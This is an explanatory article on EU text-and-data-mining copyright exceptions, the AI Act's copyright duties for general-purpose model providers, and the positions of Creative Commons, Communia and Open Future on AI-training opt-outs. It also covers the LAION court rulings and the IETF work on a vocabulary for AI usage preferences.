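# Creative Commons, the EU AI Act and opt-outs from text and data mining

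## The EU rules and the organisations involved

European Union copyright law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data, as long as they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not objected. Developers who train AI models on material from the web rely on this rule, and the EU's AI Act requires them to respect these objections. Creative Commons (CC), the non-profit behind the best-known open copyright licences, has defended the rule, often together with the Communia Association and the think tank Open Future. Many authors and publishers would rather developers had to ask first. The two sides disagree about whether the lack of an objection should count as permission, what form an objection must take, and how much developers must reveal about their training data.

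### Copyright exceptions and the 2019 directive

Copyright gives the rightsholder, the person or company that owns it, control over copying a work. A copyright exception permits a particular use, such as quotation, without the rightsholder's consent. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the copyright directive, restates the general limits on exceptions. They apply only in "certain special cases", and may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests.

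Mining needs a copyright exception because software usually has to copy a text before analysing it. Copyright does not protect bare facts, and an older exception covers some temporary copies made during a technical process, but it generally does not cover a collection that a developer downloads, cleans and stores. The directive therefore contains two mining exceptions, in Articles 3 and 4. Member states had to write both into national law, so a German court, for example, applies the German version.

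Article 3 covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and only when they mine for scientific research. A university, research institute or hospital can qualify if it works on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests all its profits in research, or pursues a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Publicly accessible libraries and museums count as heritage institutions, as do archives. A laboratory does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Partnerships with business are otherwise acceptable, and a university may use a private partner's tools to do the mining.

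Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3. The legislators were concerned that a university could pay for a journal and still be barred from mining it by the subscription terms. Article 3 therefore has no opt-out clause, Article 4(4) prevents opt-outs under Article 4 from applying to it, and Article 7(1) makes any contract term contrary to it unenforceable. A publisher may protect the security of its servers, but only as far as necessary for that purpose. The reasons appear in the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, which guide interpretation but are not rules themselves. According to Recital 17, the harm to rightsholders is minimal because only research bodies benefit, so member states should not provide for compensation. The recital applies that conclusion to the directive's mining "exceptions", in the plural, although its reasoning concerns only research.

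Both exceptions depend on lawful access. Under Recital 14, research bodies have lawful access through a subscription or an open access policy, or when the content is freely available online. Recital 18 likewise brings works on the public web within Article 4. A company that bypasses a paywall cannot rely on either exception. Neither recital addresses pirated copies on open websites.

Article 4 is the exception that matters to most AI developers. Anyone may use it "for all imaginable purposes", as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* puts it, including commercial ones. It also covers computer programs, which Article 3 does not. The miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply where rightsholders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content on the public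 web. This is the rights reservation, or opt-out. Contracts can also prohibit mining, because Article 7(1) does not protect the Article 4 exception from contrary terms. A subscription term that forbids mining is therefore unenforceable against a university doing research but can bind a company.

Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve rights in content on the public web, but under recital 18 they are the only appropriate way. The recital counts both metadata and the "terms and conditions of a website or a service" as machine-readable means, although such terms are written for people to read. Much of the later argument over how to express an opt-out goes back to that sentence of the recital. For works that are not on the public web, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Under the recital, rightsholders may also take measures to make sure that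 others respect their reservations, and a reservation against mining does not affect other uses of the work.

Neither article mentions AI training. The directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, considers it "now mostly settled" that this definition covers the training of AI models, including generative ones. He leaves open whether it covers every act of copying during training, and he cites Tim Dornis, who argues that training generative AI is not TDM.

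Quintais also describes what was probably the first ruling in the EU on the mining exceptions that is relevant to AI. In September 2024 the District Court of Hamburg ruled in a dispute between the photographer Kneschke and LAION, a non-profit whose image datasets commercial developers also use. The court accepted LAION as a research organisation and applied the German version of Article 3, under which an opt-out has no effect. A company that copies the same pictures to train a commercial model would have to rely on Article 4, which applies only if the rightsholder has not opted out.

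### The two copyright duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is a regulation, so it applies in member states without being written into national law. It does not change the mining exceptions, but it adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include large language models. Two of these duties concern copyright, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

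Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technologies where necessary. The duty to identify reservations means that a provider cannot excuse itself by never having looked for them. The Act's reference to Article 4(3) also supports the view that training counts as TDM.

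Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The provider must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the other documentation duties in Article 53 if their models do not pose systemic risk, but they must still produce both the copyright policy and the summary.

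These duties apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 106*. A developer that trains a model in California and offers it in Europe has these duties, but an organisation that only compiles datasets does not. Quintais regards this as a serious shortcoming. The Hamburg case illustrates it, because the Act does not govern mining by an organisation like LAION unless that organisation is also a model provider.

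Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine providers for breaching them came later. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which left Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, out of the August 2025 start. The European Commission says it enforces the duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

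The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the copyright duties or any other rules for general-purpose models. It also left the wording of Article 53(1) unchanged, but it changed the law on codes of practice.

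### The code of practice

A code of practice is a document that providers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act. The code for general-purpose models dates from July 2025 and has a chapter on copyright. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and interested groups could argue for their positions but did not write the text. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders' groups and member states took part in the process, which began in July 2024 and included three rounds of consultation with over 1,600 written submissions.

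The code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 53 until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard with recognised legal effect) becomes available. Providers that do not sign the code have the same obligations and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission has approved the code as adequate.

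Signing has practical advantages. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether a signatory keeps to the code, and for the first year it promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The legal advantages are smaller, and an amendment in July 2026 reduced them slightly. The original Article 56(6), as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The amendment removed that power because, according to its Recital 41, these codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A harmonised standard does grant that presumption, so authorities assume at the outset that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law.

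The template for the training-data summary appeared in the same month as the code. Unlike the code, the template is mandatory, as Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out, so a provider that refuses to sign the code must still fill in the template.

### Creative Commons, Communia and Open Future

Creative Commons is a non-profit that Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, founded in the United States in 2001, as New World Encyclopedia's *Creative Commons* records. In Creative Commons' *Who We Are* the organisation describes its origin as a response to strict copyright laws. Its main product is a set of free, standard licences with which authors give everyone permission in advance to reuse a work. Authors choose among four conditions:

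- **BY (attribution):** users must credit the author. All six CC licences include this condition.
- **NC (non-commercial):** the permission does not extend to uses aimed primarily at commercial advantage or payment.
- **ND (no derivatives):** users may pass the work on, but may not share an adapted version.
- **SA (share-alike):** users who share an adaptation must put it under the same or a compatible licence.

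A school newsletter can use a photograph under CC BY-NC if it names the photographer, but an advertising agency would have to ask for permission. ND and SA never appear together, because SA sets terms for sharing adaptations and ND forbids sharing them. The conditions bind only users who need the licence, so they do not apply where an exception such as Article 4 already permits the copying. CC stated in 2021 that its licences do not amount to opt-outs.

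CC has also lobbied on the AI Act. In October 2022, *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* called requirements on the makers of general-purpose AI unnecessary, because the Act would already cover those who built high-risk systems on top of their models. If legislators regulated general-purpose AI anyway, CC wanted the rules to spare open-source tools, partly so that AI development would not end up with a few large companies. It also said that "training AI on copyrighted works should not be limited". Before the EU institutions met to negotiate on 24 October 2023, Creative Commons and Communia summarised their views together. By then they were asking for a tailored approach to foundation models, the large models on which others build, and stressing transparency.

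Communia is a Brussels-based association that campaigns for the public domain, which it defines broadly to include uses permitted by open licences and copyright exceptions. It works mainly on EU copyright law. It grew out of an EU-funded project that began in 2007 and brought together about 50 partners from research, libraries and advocacy groups. Many of them were also CC partners, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *New Brussels Lobbying Group Communia Works For A Stronger Public Domain* (2011), and they decided to carry on when the public money ended. After the 2019 directive passed, Communia built a network of advocates in all 27 member states to influence the national laws implementing it, as the Internet Archive (2021) recounted on joining.

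Communia has written policy papers on AI and taken part in the working group on the copyright part of the code of practice. Communia (2025) says it argued during the AI Act negotiations that Articles 3 and 4 apply to AI training, and that it has supported "workable transparency requirements" since its policy paper 15, of April 2023. CC is a founding member of Communia (Creative Commons, 2018), but a Communia submission is a CC position only if CC has signed it.

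Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, also belongs to Communia. Paul Keller, who co-founded Open Future, was previously Communia's president. His commentary on the law is widely read, and Quintais cites both his early analysis of the AI Act's copyright provisions and his reading of the Hamburg judgment. Open Future's distinctive contribution has been technical work on how a machine could recognise an opt-out, and on a shared vocabulary that rightsholders could use to specify which uses they refuse.

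## Should AI training be allowed unless the rightsholder objects?

Article 4 lets a company mine the work of anyone who has not objected. Creative Commons had to take a position on this rule early because some of its licences already exclude certain uses. A photographer who chooses CC BY-NC, for example, withholds permission for commercial use, and a court might treat that as an opt-out from commercial mining. CC rejected that reading in December 2021, while most member states were still writing the directive into national law.

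### Why a CC licence is not an opt-out

*Creative Commons Statement on the Opt-Out Exception Regime* (Lazarova, Margoni and colleagues, 2021) sets out CC's argument in full. It begins with the text of the licences. Under version 4.0, a user need not comply with the licence terms where a copyright exception covers the use, so the NC condition does not apply to a company that relies on Article 4. CC argues that the condition therefore cannot reserve the right to mine.

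This argument is slightly circular, because Article 4 applies only if the rightsholder has not opted out, so its application cannot prove that the licence is not an opt-out. The conclusion still holds because Article 4(3) requires an express reservation and the NC condition does not mention mining. CC's second argument, from the purpose of the licences, also supports it. Suppose one photographer posts a picture with no licence and no opt-out, and another posts one under CC BY-NC. Companies may mine the first picture. If NC counted as an opt-out, they could not mine the second, although its photographer meant to give the public more freedom. Lazarova and colleagues call this an "incongruous result".

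If a photographer publishes a photo on her website under CC BY-NC and does not opt out, Article 4 permits a company to copy it to train a commercial image generator. The company does not have to credit her or follow the licence's ban on commercial use.

Now suppose she adds a separate machine-readable opt-out to her website. The company can no longer rely on Article 4, and the CC licence permits only non-commercial use, so the company needs her permission. A hobbyist with no commercial purpose may still mine the photograph, because the CC licence is irrevocable and the opt-out removes only the Article 4 exception. A university may also mine it for scientific research under Article 3, which applies regardless of the opt-out.

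By the same reasoning, an author who has chosen the more generous CC BY licence cannot stop commercial developers from training on her work by opting out. If the photograph is under CC BY and she opts out, the company again cannot rely on Article 4, but it can still train on the photograph because CC BY allows commercial copying. It may not have to credit her either, because version 4.0 requires credit only when someone shares the work, and private copying is not sharing.

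### The case for the opt-out rule

Creative Commons was then as permissive on policy as it was in reading its licences. In October 2022 it wrote that training on copyrighted works "should not be limited", arguing that appropriate limits on copyright serve the public interest. Communia made the case in detail six months later, in *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*.

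Communia notes that training on the open web uses works by a vast number of rightsholders, many of whom have never managed their rights or have stopped doing so. An old forum post and the manual of a defunct company are both protected by copyright, but a developer has little hope of finding anyone to ask for permission. Communia argues that developers could not use such works at all if the law required them to get permission first. Libraries have had the same problem finding rightsholders when digitising large collections.

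Article 4 keeps such works available but lets rightsholders who want control opt out, either to keep their works away from developers or so that they can negotiate a licence, alone or collectively. Communia made its support conditional on developers having to disclose their training material publicly, within reasonable limits, because creators need to know whether developers use their works before they can make an informed choice about opting out. Communia also wanted the Commission to help define technical standards for opt-outs.

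Part of the disagreement with authors' groups predates AI. Communia links the paper to its earlier recommendation that only works registered by their authors should get full copyright protection. Someone who holds that view would find it reasonable to expect rightsholders to say so if they object to mining. Copyright law currently protects a work from its creation, without registration, and many authors see this automatic protection as the whole point of copyright.

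### The case for asking first

The most developed argument for opt-in is in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study that Nicola Lucchi, a law professor in Barcelona, wrote for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Lucchi disputes that training generative AI counts as text and data mining. The study presents Lucchi's opinions, not the Parliament's.

In Lucchi's account, mining extracts facts and patterns, such as how often a term appears in scientific articles. Training a generative model also captures authors' expression, including their style, structure and composition, and the model recombines these features in outputs that can compete with the originals. Copyright protects expression but not facts, so Lucchi regards such training as closer to ordinary copying than to analysis. The EU's Court of Justice also interprets exceptions strictly, which makes it harder to stretch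 the definition of mining to cover generative training.

Lucchi finds support in the Commission's 2016 impact assessment, which gave examples such as bioinformatics and medical research but never mentioned machine learning. However, as Lucchi notes elsewhere in the study, Article 4 came from an amendment in the Parliament's legal affairs committee, so the Commission's assessment is weak evidence of what legislators wanted from Article 4. Communia cites the Parliament's summary, published after the directive passed, which gives the article's purpose as developing "data analytics and artificial intelligence".

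Even if training does count as mining, Lucchi argues, it fails the general limits on exceptions, which lawyers call the three-step test:

- **Special cases:** developers now copy works on an industrial scale, so the use is no longer special.
- **Normal exploitation:** a model's output can meet a demand that would otherwise have led a customer to a licensed work, even if it copies no passage word for word.
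- **Legitimate interests:** authors receive no payment, and developers often use their works without telling them.

The opt-out addresses much of this in principle, because a publisher that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights and negotiate. Lucchi argues that opt-outs do not work in practice. Someone may repost a picture on another site without its metadata, and once a developer has trained on it, the author cannot regain control. Lucchi adds that few rightsholders have opted out and that doing so is most burdensome for small and independent creators.

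Lucchi objects in principle that the rule "effectively treats silence as consent". The study compares it to assuming that anyone may copy a book unless the author has printed "no copying" on every page. It also compares Article 4 to open licensing, except that nobody has agreed to the licence. That comparison is uncomfortable for CC because its licences depend on authors choosing to share.

Lucchi recommends that the EU require prior permission for training generative models on protected works, support consent-based licensing systems, and legislate to make clear that Article 4 does not cover such training. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim that Article 4 already excludes it. Lucchi also concedes that this claim, if applied to all commercial training, "may overstate a legal position that remains unsettled". The AI Act's reference to Article 4(3) is further evidence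 against the claim. The argument for changing the law is stronger than the argument that it already forbids unlicensed training.

Creators' groups have focused more on consent and pay than on the definition of mining. Lucchi cites a joint letter of July 2024 in which major European creators' associations asked members of the European Parliament to end unlicensed training and reform Article 4. In May 2025 a coalition including writers, translators, journalists, performers and composers asked culture ministers for stronger safeguards and condemned the use of its members' works without consent or payment. National governments were more cautious. According to Lucchi, most member states told the Council in 2024 that existing law was generally sufficient, although a majority wanted more clarity, most often about the mining exception and its opt-out.

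### The Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, led its work on a resolution about copyright and generative AI. He had also led the committee report that introduced the Article 4 exception. The compromise amendments (European Parliament, 2026) show that his draft resolution described generative training as "currently not covered" by that article. The committee replaced this wording before it approved the text in January 2026.

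The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It has no direct legal effect. Members said current copyright law was insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and asked for an additional legal framework. They found existing opt-out systems "often impractical" and wanted the Commission to assess a small number of standard formats, with the EU's intellectual property office keeping a list of excluded works. They also took the view that lawful access excludes pirated copies, a point the directive's recitals do not address.

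The Parliament also wants developers to identify each protected work they use. If developers do not meet its transparency requirements, it wants courts to presume that they used the works in question unless they prove otherwise.

GESAC (2026) welcomed the vote on behalf of authors' societies in *European Parliament backs legislative action to protects authors' rights*. Its general manager, Adriana Moscoso del Prado, said the Parliament had recognised the need for "fairness, transparency and appropriate remuneration for creators". The composers' and songwriters' alliance ECSA (2026) called the debate long overdue and urged the Commission to act on the recommendations.

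In *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), Communia expressed disappointment with the resolution and described it as incoherent, but welcomed what it saw as recognition that the mining exceptions apply to AI training. That reading goes further than the resolution's wording. In it, the Parliament notes "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to generative training, asks for a swift clarification and lists the lawfulness of training among the open legal questions. The best evidence for Communia's view is indirect. The committee dropped Voss's statement that Article 4 does not cover training, and the Parliament complained that developers ignore mining opt-outs, which matter only if the exception applies.

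Communia's main worry was a passage about the press. After the committee vote, it warned in *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) that giving news publishers "full control" and requiring their explicit consent could take their content out of the mining exceptions. The final text is milder on training. Paragraph 5 bases control over training on a working way to exclude content, which is an opt-out. Paragraph 6 requires express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to answer a user's question. But the Parliament also wants to restore the "absolute right of creators", which supporters of opt-in can cite.

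The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* did not endorse a move to opt-in. The Commission was preparing a review of the copyright directive that would examine the effect of the mining exceptions and whether they still suited current conditions. It would also consider changes to copyright law and new measures to help rightsholders agree licences. It was also finishing a study of a central opt-out registry that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints, so that an opt-out could remain linked to a picture copied to another website.

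The Commission left the meaning of Article 4 to the Court of Justice, which then had a Hungarian case before it, *Like Company v. Google*. In a slide presentation from November, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, CC's training manager Hollich (2026) summarises the outcome as "Training is allowed under TDM, outputs may be infringement". It is unclear from the slide whether this refers to a judgment of the Court or to the non-binding opinion that an Advocate General may give beforehand. A judgment to that effect would reject Lucchi's reading of the current law, but it would not settle whether the EU should change that law.

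### Unmanaged works and failed opt-outs

Communia is right that developers cannot negotiate individually with everyone who has posted on the web. Opt-in would favour rightsholders with large catalogues and developers with the money to license them. Lucchi reports that major developers are already making licensing deals with publishers and image banks. Small developers would find such deals harder to make. When CC opposed limits on training in 2022, it was worried about a few large companies controlling AI.

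Lucchi proposes collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses many works and distributes the money. An ordinary collective licence covers only the organisation's members, so it does not solve the problem of unmanaged works. An extended collective licence also covers non-members, but Article 12 of the copyright directive, which allows member states to use such licences, lets non-members exclude their works. A non-member who never responds is therefore included, much as under Article 4, but has a claim to payment. Lucchi also proposes a statutory payment scheme, which would address the complaint about money but not the one about consent, because it could pay authors without getting permission from each of them.

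A weakness of Communia's position is that it depends on opt-outs that people can use and developers can detect. Authors learn from disclosure only after their works have been copied, and a better opt-out standard helps only with future copying. The low number of opt-outs does not settle the question either, because some rightsholders may be content for developers to use their works, while others may never have heard of Article 4 or may publish on platforms where they cannot add a machine-readable signal.

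Communia also assumed in 2023 that models do not store copies of the works used to train them. Courts have since reached different conclusions. According to Hollich, a German court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model, while a UK court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies. If a model retains a work, it is harder to describe the training as only analysis.

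### How Creative Commons changed its view

CC still opposes broader copyright. In its current principles, it says that the commons, the stock of works that people can freely share and reuse, is under threat, "but expanding copyright is not the solution". Its view of the threat has changed since 2022, when it wanted to keep copyright from restricting AI. It now believes that the way companies build AI can discourage people from sharing.

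In a 2024 paper, Creative Commons (CC) called broad opt-outs blunt instruments. In June 2025 it proposed an alternative called CC signals, a set of standard preferences that people who hold content could use to tell AI developers what they expect in return for using it. CC wanted communities to adopt the signals together because, in the words of its general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, one person's preference is "inconsequential in the machine age". CC designed the signals for people who were willing to keep sharing on certain terms, so an author who wanted to refuse all machine reuse did not need one.

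Early critics were concerned more with the feeling that AI companies were imposing AI on everyone than with the details. CC largely agreed. In *Why CC Signals* (2025), it described the companies' current practices as a threat to the commons and feared that people would eventually stop sharing in public. It wanted a path between a free-for-all and "an internet of paywalls", which it said copyright would not provide.

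The original signals relied on developers' goodwill. CC had planned a first test version for November 2025, but *CC Signals* (2025) shows that in December it was still looking for dataset custodians to join a pilot with the Mozilla Data Collective. By April 2026 it had accepted its community's main criticism. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* acknowledges that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power" and that in some cases "conditional access is better than no access". This was a considerable change for an organisation built on giving permission in advance.

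CC decided against rewriting its licences to deal with AI. They cover only copyright and related rights, and users rely on every CC licence of a given type having the same terms. CC's supporters also disagree sharply about attempts to control uses beyond copyright, which some regard as a betrayal of the open movement and others consider essential. *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*, published by CC in July 2026, described the same split at a meeting of legal, policy and technical experts. CC now planned legally enforceable tools, which it would test first with a small group of organisations that manage open collections. It also warned that tools which went too far to satisfy creators could harm the commons.

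Creative Commons has barely changed its advice on the existing licences. Its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, still encourages authors to choose the most flexible licence that suits their aims, but acknowledges that licensing alone cannot solve the problems AI creates. Hollich's reason is that stricter licences make a work less useful to people and do little to stop AI developers. In the EU, this is true of a licence without an opt-out. An author who also opts out has more reason to choose carefully, because CC BY-NC then excludes commercial developers, whereas CC BY does not.

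On 2 and 3 November 2026 CC met open knowledge organisations in Chicago to refine the first legal tool, and in *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) it announced a public test version for 2027. European law leaves limited room for such a tool. A company that can rely on Article 4 needs no permission, so a rightsholder cannot impose conditions without first opting out or controlling access to the work by contract. If the work is already under CC BY, the company can still rely on that licence after an opt-out. Enforceable signals could therefore be more useful for new collections than for the works that people have already shared most freely.

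## How should an opt-out be expressed?

The case for Article 4 depends on opt-outs that machines can recognise, but the copyright directive does not specify a format. Publishers and technology companies have since devised many formats. A crawler, the program that collects web pages for a developer, may support only a few.

### A picture on two websites

Some opt-out signals apply to a location on the web. The most common is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers may visit. Suppose a photographer posts her pictures on her own site and uses robots.txt to block AI crawlers. A travel blog then copies one of the pictures. Crawlers that obey her file will not take the picture from her site, but they may take it from the blog, where the blogger controls robots.txt. Article 4(3) concerns reserving the use of a work, not of a copy at one address, so she could argue that her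 opt-out also covers the blog's copy. However, a crawler visiting the blog would have no way to detect that opt-out.

Other signals are attached to the work itself. If the photographer writes her opt-out into the image file's metadata, the opt-out goes to the blog with the picture, unless the blog's software removes the metadata, as web software often does.

A registry could avoid both problems. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes how one might work, based on the study that the European Commission ordered. Software computes a fingerprint from the image itself, and a developer checks it against a central EU list of opt-outs. The fingerprint still works if someone renames the file, converts it to another format or makes a nearly identical copy. The study concluded that such a registry could be useful, and Creative Commons proposed an EU registry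 of opt-outs in *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for the Commission. The registry would not decide who owns a work, so it would need a way to deal with people who register other people's pictures.

Even on the photographer's own site, robots.txt controls only whether a crawler may fetch a page, not what the crawler's owner does with the page afterwards. Site operators get around this by writing different rules for different crawlers. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site operators, gives the example of OpenAI, which runs GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search in ChatGPT. A site can block the first and admit the second. This works only if the operator knows the crawler's name and the company uses separate crawlers for separate purposes.

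### The Hamburg appeal ruling

A rightsholder might prefer to write "no data mining" in a website's terms and conditions, which recital 18 of the directive counts as machine-readable means. *Kneschke v. LAION*, the Hamburg case about a photographer's pictures in an AI dataset, raised the question of whether that is enough, because the pictures were on a platform whose terms reserved rights in plain language. The district court decided the case under the research exception, but suggested in passing that such terms could count as machine-readable because language models can process ordinary text.

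In December 2025 the appeal court disagreed, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) recounts. It held that software must be able to interpret an opt-out, not just capture its text, so that an automated process leaves the work out. The platform's terms failed this test because they did not mention text and data mining, and software would have had to work out whether they covered it. The court judged this by the technology available in the second half of 2021, when LAION used the pictures.

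The court therefore found that LAION's copying fell under Article 4, which companies rely on, as well as Article 3. However, LAION had fed the pictures into an existing model to check whether their descriptions matched, so the copying in dispute was not itself AI training.

Courts elsewhere in the EU need not follow the Hamburg court, which relied largely on the explanatory memorandum to the German law. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court had also required an opt-out that automated systems could detect and process in practice. But in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping or data mining in a policy on a public web page, which comes close to treating anything online as machine-readable. Neither the Amsterdam case nor the Danish one was about AI training.

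Open Future agrees with the Hamburg test, because an opt-out that software cannot act on defeats the purpose of requiring machine-readability, but it criticises the ruling for settling little about the present. Language models that can extract meaning from ordinary text became widely available after 2021, and Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way on identical facts from 2025. The same sentence in a website's terms could be ineffective against a crawler in 2021 and effective against one a few years later. Developers would then have to run a language model over the terms of every site they visit and rely on its output. LAION argued on appeal that restrictions should count only if software can find, understand and classify them without risk of misinterpretation.

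### Open Future's vocabulary

Open Future concluded that better formats would not be enough without agreement on what the signals mean. The policy brief *Divergent mechanisms, elusive vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) separates three layers of an opt-out. The vocabulary defines the uses that someone can refuse, such as AI training. The format carries the refusal, for example in robots.txt or an image's metadata. Enforcement depends on local law, so the same signal may bind a developer in the EU and have no legal effect elsewhere. If every format used the same vocabulary, a developer would still have to support several formats but would not have to guess what "no AI" meant in each.

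In March 2025 Open Future's *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training and other forms* (2025) proposed a vocabulary of three uses, each contained in the one before:

- **Text and data mining:** everything within the directive's definition.
- **AI training:** the part of mining that consists of training AI models.
- **Generative AI training:** the training of models that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images.

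A newspaper that refuses only generative AI training still lets a company use its articles to train a spam filter. If the newspaper refuses all AI training, the company may not train the spam filter but may still count how often politicians' names appear. Refusing text and data mining rules out all these uses. Having separate options lets rightsholders keep their work out of chatbot training while still allowing ordinary statistical analysis.

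### The IETF working group

The proposal went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In January 2025 the IETF had approved a working group on AI preferences to define a vocabulary and specify how to attach it to web content. The group aimed to finish by August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply. In May it adopted Open Future's vocabulary as its starting point, though this did not mean that members agreed with the content. Paul Keller became one of the editors.

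Work stalled after a meeting in London that July. Keller describes three disputes:

- **Use after training:** publishers wanted to refuse the use of their pages as input to finished models, especially for summaries that replace a visit to the site. AI developers opposed this. Some public-interest groups also worried that it would give site owners more control than copyright does and restrict freedom of expression.
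- **Search:** publishers wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses, because a dominant search engine did not let them refuse AI summaries without leaving its index. Developers that also run search engines replied that search now relies so heavily on AI that they could not offer it for pages that refused all AI uses.
- **A catch-all category:** some members thought that a category as wide as text and data mining would block too many legitimate uses. Others wanted it because generative AI had arrived before rightsholders could object to it by name.

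Some members also feared that legislators would turn a voluntary technical standard into law, and this fear grew when the EU's code of practice referred to future versions of robots.txt. By the end of 2025, after contentious meetings in Zurich and Montreal, the chairs had cut the draft to two categories, foundation model training and search, neither of which had settled support.

The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still has two categories and includes a warning that it does not reflect consensus. "AI model training" now means using a work to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, which is close to the narrowest of Open Future's three uses. The draft no longer covers the two broader uses, so a newspaper cannot use this vocabulary to refuse all mining, or even to refuse the use of its articles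 to train a spam filter.

"Search" covers applications whose main purpose is to select works and send users to them. Results must link to the original location, and any excerpts must help users judge whether a result is relevant. A search company may train models on the pages, but only for this kind of search. That answers the search companies' objection. However, publishers cannot refuse AI-generated summaries, because these do not count as search and no other category in the August draft covers them.

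For each category, a signal can allow the use, disallow it or leave the preference unknown. If signals conflict, the most restrictive one applies. In the photographer's case, an opt-out in the picture's metadata would override permission in the blog's robots.txt if the metadata survived and the crawler could read it. The draft does not require anyone to obey the signals, and they do not affect copyright exceptions. It also does not say how to treat an unknown preference, but in the EU, Article 4 permits mining by default.

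By October the latest draft distinguished between AI training, AI input and search, according to AI観測ラボ. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group had made progress on defining training and had mostly agreed on search, but was still arguing about finished models' use of content.

At the end of October, before the group had finished, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. In Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site operator writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but puts a purpose, such as AI training, where the name of a crawler normally goes. One rule can then address every crawler that recognises it, so operators no longer need to keep a list of names. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper notes that it could become the standard in practice,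 since all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027.

The opt-out uses the working group's definition of AI training and comes with no equivalent signal for search. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which its Gemini models draw on web pages while answering a question. If the other companies apply it only to training, the same line in robots.txt will mean different things to different companies, the confusion that Open Future wanted a vocabulary to prevent.

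In late November, the working group was also still meeting resistance over competition law. Members had raised the subject increasingly often, and the chairs announced in Nottingham (2026), *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, that they would treat sustained arguments about it as disruptive.

### Uses that CC wants to protect

CC's main contribution to the group is about which uses an opt-out should not affect. In May 2026, it argued that the tools people use against AI companies treat all machine use the same. News publishers that block bots also hinder web archives, and X's decision to charge for access to its data has hurt researchers.

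In April 2026 a CC employee submitted a draft to the IETF, Zehta (2026), *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions*, that would add a section on public-interest uses to the vocabulary. It lists four:

- Anyone may use works to detect malicious content.
- End users may use them for translation and other localisation, and for accessibility tools such as automatic captions.
- Organisations that preserve the expressed preferences may use works for public archiving.
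- Cultural heritage institutions and not-for-profit research or educational organisations may use them for analysis and research.

These uses would be exempt "regardless of the preferences expressed", so a site owner would not have to tick a box to permit them and could not use the signal to forbid them.

The group's August draft did not include the exclusions. They fit awkwardly with its approach, because Keller and Thomson expressly do not address the situations or purposes that might justify ignoring a preference. Their general statement that signals do not affect copyright exceptions protects a European university, which can rely on Article 3, but not an archive in a country without a suitable exception.

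Article 4(3) lists no exempt purposes, so an opt-out applies even when the purpose is worthy. A company that trains a filter to detect harmful uploads cannot rely on Article 3 instead, but CC's draft would exempt it from the signal.

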